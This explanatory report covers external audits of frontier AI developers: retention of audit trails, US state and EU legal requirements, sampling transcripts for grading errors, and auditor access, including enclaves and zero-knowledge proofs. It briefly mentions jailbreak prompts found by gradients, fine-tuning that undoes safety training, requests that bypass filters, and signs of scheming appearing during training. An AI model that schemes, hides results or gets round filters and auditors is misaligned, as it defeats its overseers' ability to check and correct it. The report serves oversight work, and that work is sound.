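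The company can avoid much of the conflict by keeping personal data out of the chain. It can store conversations separately and put only their hashes in the trail, so that it can later delete a conversation without breaking the chain. After a deletion, an auditor could still confirm that the entry existed but could no longer read the conversation. Hashing also doesn't anonymize something short and predictable, such as an email address, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

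Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. To erase an event, the company destroys its key. But the researchers' software derives the keys for a whole batch of events from one batch key and could generate the destroyed key again, so the company also has to destroy or replace the batch key. The researchers don't claim that erasing events this way satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining metadata can identify someone.

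Researchers also disagree about how much to record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text, and warn that companies could use the logs to monitor their own workers. For release decisions, a reasonable compromise is to keep the audit trail for years, since it contains little personal data beyond staff names, and to delete user conversations much sooner unless an incident or a legal retention period requires the company to keep them.

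## What law and agreements require developers to record, keep and show

Law partly determines how long a developer keeps its records and who may read them. Three US states and the European Union now require frontier developers to describe how they manage serious risks, and six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors. Most of these rules call for documents such as policies and summaries, and fewer require a developer to keep the test logs behind those documents.

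| Regime | Who is covered | Start date | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more duties for those with revenue over $500 million | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Independent audit every year for the larger group |
| California, SB 53 | The same two groups | January 1, 2026 | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | January 1, 2027 | None required |
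| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market, with more duties for the most powerful models | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | The European Commission may examine a model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Self-assessment for most, an outside body for some |
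| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | External auditor (voluntary) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that applies | Published in December 2023 | Certification body (voluntary) |

### Who has to comply in Illinois, and when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the strongest audit requirement. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on July 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The discrepancy does not affect any of the deadlines.

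Under the act, a frontier developer is one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need an audit. A start-up with revenue below that threshold that trained an equally capable model on investors' money would have to publish a basic report on the model but would not have to hire an auditor.

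The act is mainly about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An auditor under this act therefore has no duty to check, for example, whether a model treats men and women alike.

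The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers' duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin a year later. A company that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins. It must then "annually retain" an auditor. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear in late 2028 or later.

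### What an Illinois developer has to write down

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover, among other things, the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply when a model crosses one, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models the developer uses internally. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

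A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card or model card containing this information is enough. The summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act doesn't set a later start date for transparency reports, so the requirement appears to begin in 2027, although the summaries refer to a framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028.

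Large developers must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A developer may redact a published document only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

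But the act does not expressly require developers to keep evaluation logs. A developer could publish a summary of a hacking test, keep the full summary for five years and delete the transcripts after a month. Whether this would break the law depends largely on what the developer had promised in its framework. A developer that wants its auditor to confirm its results should therefore include a retention period for test records in the framework. The auditor can then check whether the developer kept to it.

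### What the Illinois auditor examines

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. Section 10 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor can't test compliance with either of these rules by reading policies alone.

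In the earlier example, the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that passed 15% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model's published score was 12%. If that promise is in the framework, an auditor checking compliance has to establish whether the model reached the threshold, not just that the framework contains one. The auditor therefore has to examine the log, how the developer treated crashes, and the test run that an engineer abandoned two days earlier.

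The required audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection because they are in other sections of the act, although the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. A developer can also comply through an equivalent federal law or guidance document if the state agency designates one. To qualify, the federal rules must require audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessments, which is more than Illinois clearly requires.

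The Illinois General Assembly set four main conditions for the auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. The act does not require the auditor to hold a licence, limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or expressly prohibit an auditor from reviewing controls that it helped to design.

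### What the auditor may see and take away

The developer has to give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may impose security measures to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For example, it can require the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement and read documents on the developer's premises, and it can limit note-taking, copying and the removal of material.

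These restrictions govern how the auditor handles the evidence, but they do not entitle the company to withhold evidence that the audit needs. Disputes are still likely, because the act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. It also doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model to rerun tests. An auditor can argue that a particular audit requires them, but would do better to put both into the contract.

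Limits on note-taking could cause more trouble than a requirement to read on site. Auditing standards generally require auditors to document their evidence well enough for an experienced colleague to understand how they reached their conclusions. An auditor who read 200 transcripts on site without being allowed to take notes would have trouble meeting that requirement. The legislature evidently expected auditors to have notes, because the act exempts their notes and working papers from public-records requests if these reach the state. As a workable compromise, the auditor could write working papers on the premises, and the developer could store them, sealed, for a later reviewer. The auditor could take away a checksum of each file to show that nobody had altered it.

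### The audit report, and who can read it

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10
- any material deviations, with an explanation and the reasons for them, and any recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior staff to carry out these duties and given them enough authority
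- the people who worked on the audit
- any conflicts of interest, and the procedures for managing them
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information examined
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The act doesn't state whether the conclusion must give limited or reasonable assurance. The section on method should let readers tell which they are getting, unless the developer redacts too much of it.

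Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. These two authorities can also ask for access to the report, but the act describes this too as access "with redactions". The act also exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have thought they might obtain one. As the act is written, the auditor is the only outsider with a clear right to unredacted material.

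The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". If "a frontier model" means one that the audit covered, a company that withdrew the last such model in June 2030 could destroy the report in June 2035. If it means any frontier model, a company that always has one deployed would have to keep every report indefinitely. Following the longer reading is safer and costs almost nothing.

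The state agency can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required statement of its identity, owners and contacts, or for leaving false information in it. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations of the audit and framework rules, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Failing to have an audit or to follow the framework is a violation. An unfavourable audit is not, but it could give the attorney general evidence of one. Customers and investors may also react more strongly to a published report of deviations than the company would to a fine.

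### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026, and Illinois copied much of it. Both laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and both require large developers to publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments at release. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must keep the redacted information for five years. Incident reports are normally due within 15 days in California, compared with 72 hours in Illinois. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use third parties to assess risks, but not to hire an auditor.

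New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The governor and the legislature later rewrote the act to follow California's law more closely.

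Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks that together they amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. This is true of frameworks and transparency reports but not of audits. Latham & Watkins found no counterpart to the Illinois audit in California or New York law, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had tried and failed to get one into the earlier laws. Illinois may still set national practice, because its auditors will examine company-wide frameworks and the reports will be public.

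Two California bills addressed the supply of auditors. In its 2025 version, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditor misconduct. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in court. Illinois has neither an auditor register nor state-approved certifiers. California's deadline for passing bills from the 2025–2026 session was August 31, 2026, so an auditor should check the final history of both bills before treating either as a requirement.

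### The European Union

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. The rules for models cover general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable. The provider of such a model must document its design, training and testing, including evaluation results, and keep the documentation up to date. The provider must give it to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version, and the public gets a summary of the training data. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

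Providers of the most powerful models, which the act describes as having systemic risk, must also test them for serious dangers, document adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group, a threshold ten times lower than in the American laws. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. Unlike the Illinois law, the act does not require providers to commission an annual audit.

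The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories keep their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. For a model with systemic risk, they also send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, but the public may get only a summary. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

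High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, face stricter documentation rules. The provider must keep a technical file for ten years that includes the test logs and test reports, with the reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This is the clearest requirement in any of these laws to keep the evidence an auditor most needs. The requirement would apply to a frontier model only as part of a high-risk system, and the company that builds that system may not have the original developer's logs.

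High-risk systems must also record events automatically while in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. An auditor who comes once a year could therefore find that a company had lawfully deleted half of the year's logs. In December, for example, the auditor may be unable to check a claim that a person reviewed every rejected application in January.

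The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the start of the high-risk rules. For listed uses such as hiring, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The rules for general-purpose models kept their earlier dates.

### The White House accord

No US federal law requires audits of frontier developers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to implement "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate internal and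 external auditors' reports. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will turn these steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The reported terms set no retention period for records and give the auditor no right of access. They also don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, so the board committee may be the only reader of the full report.

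On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). Each company is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date has been set for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

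The deadlines are in an awkward order, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would presumably use, which the company will write itself. The board committees may also meet before there are any audit findings to review. Hiring early could still help if the auditors comment on the draft standards and ask the companies to start keeping logs and lodging hashes in January. However, an auditor who writes the standards and then audits against them would be reviewing their own work.

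The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit either. A federal document qualifies only if it requires independent audits and has incident-reporting rules at least roughly equivalent to the state's, and the accord requires nothing. Duball mentions earlier attempts in Congress to override state AI rules, so federal law could still change this before 2028.

### Certificates for management systems

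A developer may also offer an auditor a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. To get the certificate, a company has to show an outside certification body that it assesses risks, considers how its systems affect people, keeps certain documents, audits itself and corrects faults. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

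The certificate is evidence that, within a stated scope, the company had a working process when the certifier assessed it. It isn't a finding about any model. A certified company might have a sound procedure for approving releases and still approve a dangerous model, or run its tests properly with a benchmark that doesn't detect the danger. The auditor should first read the scope, because a certificate for a company's business products may not cover its research models. The auditor can then use the certified procedures to identify records to request. If a procedure requires a signed approval for every release, the auditor can ask for the last ten approvals.

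Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, an accountants' body. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with tests of the company's AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. This comes closer to evidence about a product, but the results cover only the version and risks that the assessors tested.

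Illinois requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates international standards into its framework, so the framework may well mention ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace the annual audit, which tests compliance with the Illinois act.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that without them developers are left to assess their own work. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* describes the Illinois audit as an attempt to stop "the fox from guarding the henhouse". OpenAI's misconfigured medical benchmark supports this argument, since outsiders had to rely on the company to find and disclose the mistake. A mandate matters most for companies that would not disclose such mistakes voluntarily. Speaking to Rugaber and colleagues about the White House accord, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University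 of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing when the consequences of incidents will grow as models improve.

Critics worry that companies will treat audits as a formality, and the Illinois criteria give some reason for that worry. Each developer writes the framework it must follow. One company might promise stronger safeguards for any model that passes 15% of a named test, while another might promise to "consider further measures where appropriate". The second company could pass its audit much more easily, so mandating audits could encourage vague promises. Developers must publish and justify material changes, which discourages them from weakening a precise framework later, but not from writing a vague one at the start. Requiring each threshold to include a minimum level of detail, such as a named test, a number and a rule for counting failures,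 would do more to solve this than stricter rules for auditors.

People also disagree about who is qualified to carry out the audits. Bramwell's objection that the profession does not yet exist applies to Illinois, although MultiState counts about a year and a half to build one between the bill's passage and the start of the audit requirement. Desai finds a similar gap in the White House accord, which doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

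In both regimes the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as employers do under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. An audit firm that depends on a few large clients may hesitate to criticise them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. Listed companies also choose their financial auditors, but the PCAOB inspects those firms and can discipline them. Neither Illinois nor the accord has such a body. That auditor and Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, would both profit from rules that favour established auditors, though this doesn't make their objection wrong.

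Other critics think audits are the wrong instrument, or at least not enough. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Audits can support liability, however, because someone suing a developer needs evidence and could start with a published report of deviations from the developer's own framework. Desai warns that expensive assurance could exclude smaller firms, but the Illinois revenue threshold exempts them.

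The Illinois mandate seems worth having despite its weak criteria, mainly because auditors must disclose their method and what kind of information they examined. If the first reports in 2028 show that auditors read policies and interviewed managers but did not examine any test logs, legislators and customers can ask for more thorough audits.

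## What an auditor can verify, and with what access

The Illinois law entitles an auditor to the materials an audit reasonably needs, which depend on the claim the auditor is checking. In the hacking test from the earlier examples, a model passed 24 of 200 tasks, or 12%, and the developer had promised stronger safeguards at 15%. The table lists five claims the developer might make about the test and the release.

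| Claim | What documents can settle | What needs more access |
|---|---|---|
| The score was 12% | The auditor can count the passes in the full log and read answers to look for grading errors | Rerunning the test on the same checkpoint, to check that the log is genuine |
| The developer ran the test as described | The auditor can compare the log's settings, prompts and dates with the published description | Watching the run, or using hardware that certifies what it ran |
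| The developer left out no bad result | Documents can disprove this, for instance if the audit trail mentions an abandoned run, but can't prove it | Records of computing use, and interviews with staff |
| A filter was active throughout March | Change records and the filter's own log can show when it was running | Server records of all traffic, to find requests that never reached the filter |
| Customers get the model that the developer tested | Matching hashes in the test and release records support this | Checking the weights on the company's servers |

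An auditor can't verify the filter claim from the filter's log alone, because requests that bypass the filter don't appear there. The log would not have shown the contractor chats that Anthropic ran without filters. An auditor who also had server records could compare totals. If the model answered 1,000,000 requests in March and the filter recorded 950,000 decisions, then 5% of requests bypassed the filter.

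An auditor who can't inspect the company's servers can still test the last claim by statistically comparing the product's answers with those of the tested model, but this method has limits.

### Reading a sample of transcripts

An auditor usually can't read thousands of transcripts, but can learn a lot about the grading from a random sample. If the grader got 5% of the transcripts wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* transcripts contains none of these errors is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 transcripts this is about 4.9%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If the grader got only 1% wrong, the auditor would need 299 transcripts for the same chance. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the error rate.

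The formula assumes a very large log. In a log of 200 transcripts with ten errors, a sample of 51 is enough. The auditor also has to notice the error. An auditor who spots only four out of five errors would need 74 transcripts from a large log.

If an auditor finds no grading errors in a random sample of 59 transcripts, an error rate of 5% or more is unlikely, but a lower rate could still matter. In the hacking test, if six of the 200 answers (3%) were correct but marked as failures, the true score would be 15% rather than the reported 12%. Only mistakes among the 176 failures can raise the score, so the auditor should sample from those. A random sample of 69 failures would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. The auditor must also draw the sample, since a developer could pick transcripts that were graded correctly.

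### Runs that never reached the log

An auditor can't sample a run that the developer didn't log. If the developer ran the hacking test five times and kept one log, an auditor could read all 200 transcripts in that log and find nothing wrong. The missing runs matter because scores vary by chance. A model with a true success rate of 15% would score 12% or less in about 14% of runs. In five independent runs, at least one score would be that low about half of the time, and the developer could publish only that score.

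Developers have been able to choose among results in this way. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites a finding that Meta tested 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Meta had a reason to pick the highest score, whereas a developer testing for danger may prefer the lowest.

Every run uses processors, so an auditor could use records of computing use to detect runs missing from the logs. The auditor can compare processor time as well as the number of jobs used in the audit-trail example. Suppose a full run of the hacking test takes about 40 processor-hours. The developer hands over 12 logs, which account for 480 hours, but the testing team's usage records show 760. The other 280 hours would be enough for seven more runs. Some of that time may have gone on debugging or idle machines, so the auditor should ask about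 it before concluding that the developer hid anything.

This works much less well for a whole company. If a developer used 10 million processor-hours in a quarter and could account for 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 hours would be enough for 2,500 runs of the test. Brundage and colleagues consider such accounting technically difficult and expect auditors with limited access to take the developer's word about computing use. They suggest other checks for omissions, including random samples of logs, comparisons of public and private documents, and protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do.

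### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and documentary access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access and calls access to documentation "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input the auditor sends | Run benchmarks and try attacks |
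| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide attacks |
| White-box | The weights, the activations (the signals inside the model as it works) and the ability to fine-tune | Calculate stronger attacks, study what the model represents internally and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities |
| Documentary | Code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Trace faults to their source and judge how the developer responded to them |

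An auditor can find failures with black-box access, but its main weakness is that it can't show there are none, because a model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use them to search for prompts that produce harmful answers. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them.

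Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. Developers train their models not to use dangerous knowledge, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo that training. An auditor who can't fine-tune the model may therefore mistake a suppressed ability for a missing one. This mistake would be serious if an attacker could restore the ability by stealing the weights or fine-tuning the model through the developer's service.

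Casper and colleagues also consider an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander in this way. They acknowledge that these methods are imperfect, and a classifier may fail because it is a poor one.

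*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that black-box audits show how the system behaves in practice, work for any type of model, and carry less risk than audits with deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access when an audit calls for more scrutiny.

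The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. White-box access would help an auditor find out whether 12% understates the model's hacking ability, but it would reveal nothing about an unreported run. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret a result.

### The risk of leaks

Developers worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. A competitor could learn valuable secrets from an auditor, and a criminal with a copy of the weights could run the model without filters.

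Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can analyse the weights while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer could build an interface through which auditors run their own analyses but can't copy the model. Auditors could also develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. Neither arrangement is completely safe. Some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem.

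An auditor who needs unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company. One precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and legal penalties would give auditors more reason to keep secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

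Developers can also monitor the auditor's equipment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists possible safeguards for evaluators who work inside a company, including company-managed devices, session time limits, background checks, escorts and logs of what the evaluator does. It warns that too much control over the evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility. A developer that logs every search an auditor makes can see what the auditor suspects. Staff outside the team under audit could keep those logs and let the team's managers see them only after a suspected breach.

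In September 2026, frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, welcomed the commitment but warned that it may not achieve much if the evaluators lack resources or the companies ignore their findings.

### Tests inside protected hardware

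If auditors send unpublished questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer can read them and could train its next model on them. Running the test on protected hardware can keep the questions hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the auditor.

The hardware is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the same kind of isolated processing that Atlas uses for provenance records. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that it encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operating system can't read the contents. The processor can also produce a signed report, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the code and configuration it started with. The report includes a fresh number chosen by the person checking it, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. A test for two parties who don't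 trust each other then works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the code that the enclave will run and on who will receive the results.
2. The enclave produces an attestation, which the parties use to check that it has loaded the agreed code.
3. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the questions, both in encrypted form.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

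The first step is difficult if both sides also want to keep some of their code secret. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper led by Andrew Trask of the privacy organisation OpenMined, describes a method that lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only approved functions with no connection to the network. An auditor can therefore approve code without reading all of it and still know that it can't send the questions to the developer.

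Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. The researchers next aim to use clusters of several processors. They estimate the extra computing at less than 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements, so most of the effort was staff time spent on legal agreements and code review. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI used a far smaller model, GPT-2, and only five sample questions. The computation in that trial took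 just over a minute, according to MINT Research, while *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours.

The 2026 test still required some trust in Google. The researchers couldn't inspect or restrict all the code, and AVERI went ahead knowing this. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm what was in it. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and neither published a safety score. The pilot is good evidence that the method is practical, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe the model is.

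An attested test can support the claims that the developer reported the score correctly and ran the agreed test. It can't rule out earlier runs outside the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the results in a public registry so that users can check that they are dealing with an audited model. This would help support the claim about the deployed model, but only if the servers that customers use can also produce attestations.

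Some providers already offer this. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, which uses such hardware to protect customers' prompts. An auditor could compare stored attestations with the published code to find out what ran on a particular day. But the hardware alone doesn't make a service trustworthy. Miller also reports that a reseller disconnected three AI providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of the three apparently runs models only on protected hardware.

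### Proofs that don't reveal the weights

A developer can also prove a score without revealing the weights by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing the secret behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to model evaluations. The developer fixes the private weights, runs the model on public test questions, and publishes a proof that those weights produced the outputs. Anyone can then check the stated accuracy or fairness score without having to trust a chip manufacturer.

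South and colleagues demonstrated the method on a sample of real-world models, and the computing required varied by model. Generating a proof generally takes far more computing than running the model, so the method suits small models better than frontier ones. The test questions in their system are public, so the developer could have trained the model on them and still produced a valid proof. A proof also covers only the run that the developer chose to prove, so the developer can still omit other results, as it can with protected hardware.

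### Judging a company by one model, or a system by its parts

An auditor can verify every claim about one model and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A frontier developer typically has many models and versions, and a favourable audit of the best-known product is little evidence about the others. For example, an auditor who tested only Claude Fable couldn't vouch for the looser filters on Claude Mythos.

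Auditors can make a similar mistake by testing the parts of a system separately. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a filter blocks 90% of them. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of requests get past both, but as many as 10% do if the same disguise works against both. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single chat may still give the same help in pieces over several chats, or as part of an agent that performs many steps.

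The error can also make a system look worse than it is, since strong controls may keep the risk from a dangerous model low. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to test the system under real operating conditions and use it as its customers would, for example through its programming interface. It also advises them to consider what would happen if the safeguards failed, which requires a separate test with the safeguards off.

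A security audit can also miss a serious weakness if it examines only part of a company's defenses. A company might protect its public service well but store its model weights insecurely, and anyone who stole the weights could bypass all the service's protections. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together.

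Tests of the final checkpoint can also miss problems that arose earlier. In a July 2026 proposal that MINT Research summarises, Apollo argued that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and become harder to detect before release. Apollo wants outside assessors to examine whole training runs, with three tiers of access. In the first tier, assessors would test intermediate checkpoints. In the second, they would inspect the training data and the model's behaviour in training. In the third, they would review how the developer responded to warning signs, which would require the developer to record every change made during the run and the reason for it.

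A company-wide audit costs more than an audit of one system, and a limited budget may leave little time for any one model. An auditor can reasonably examine a single system instead, provided that the auditor states this limit in the report and the company doesn't present the result as approval of everything it does.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

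| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with the option of turning filters off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
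| 2: moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of test logs; computing records; safety cases; staff across the company | Carelessness; departures from policy; selective reporting in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
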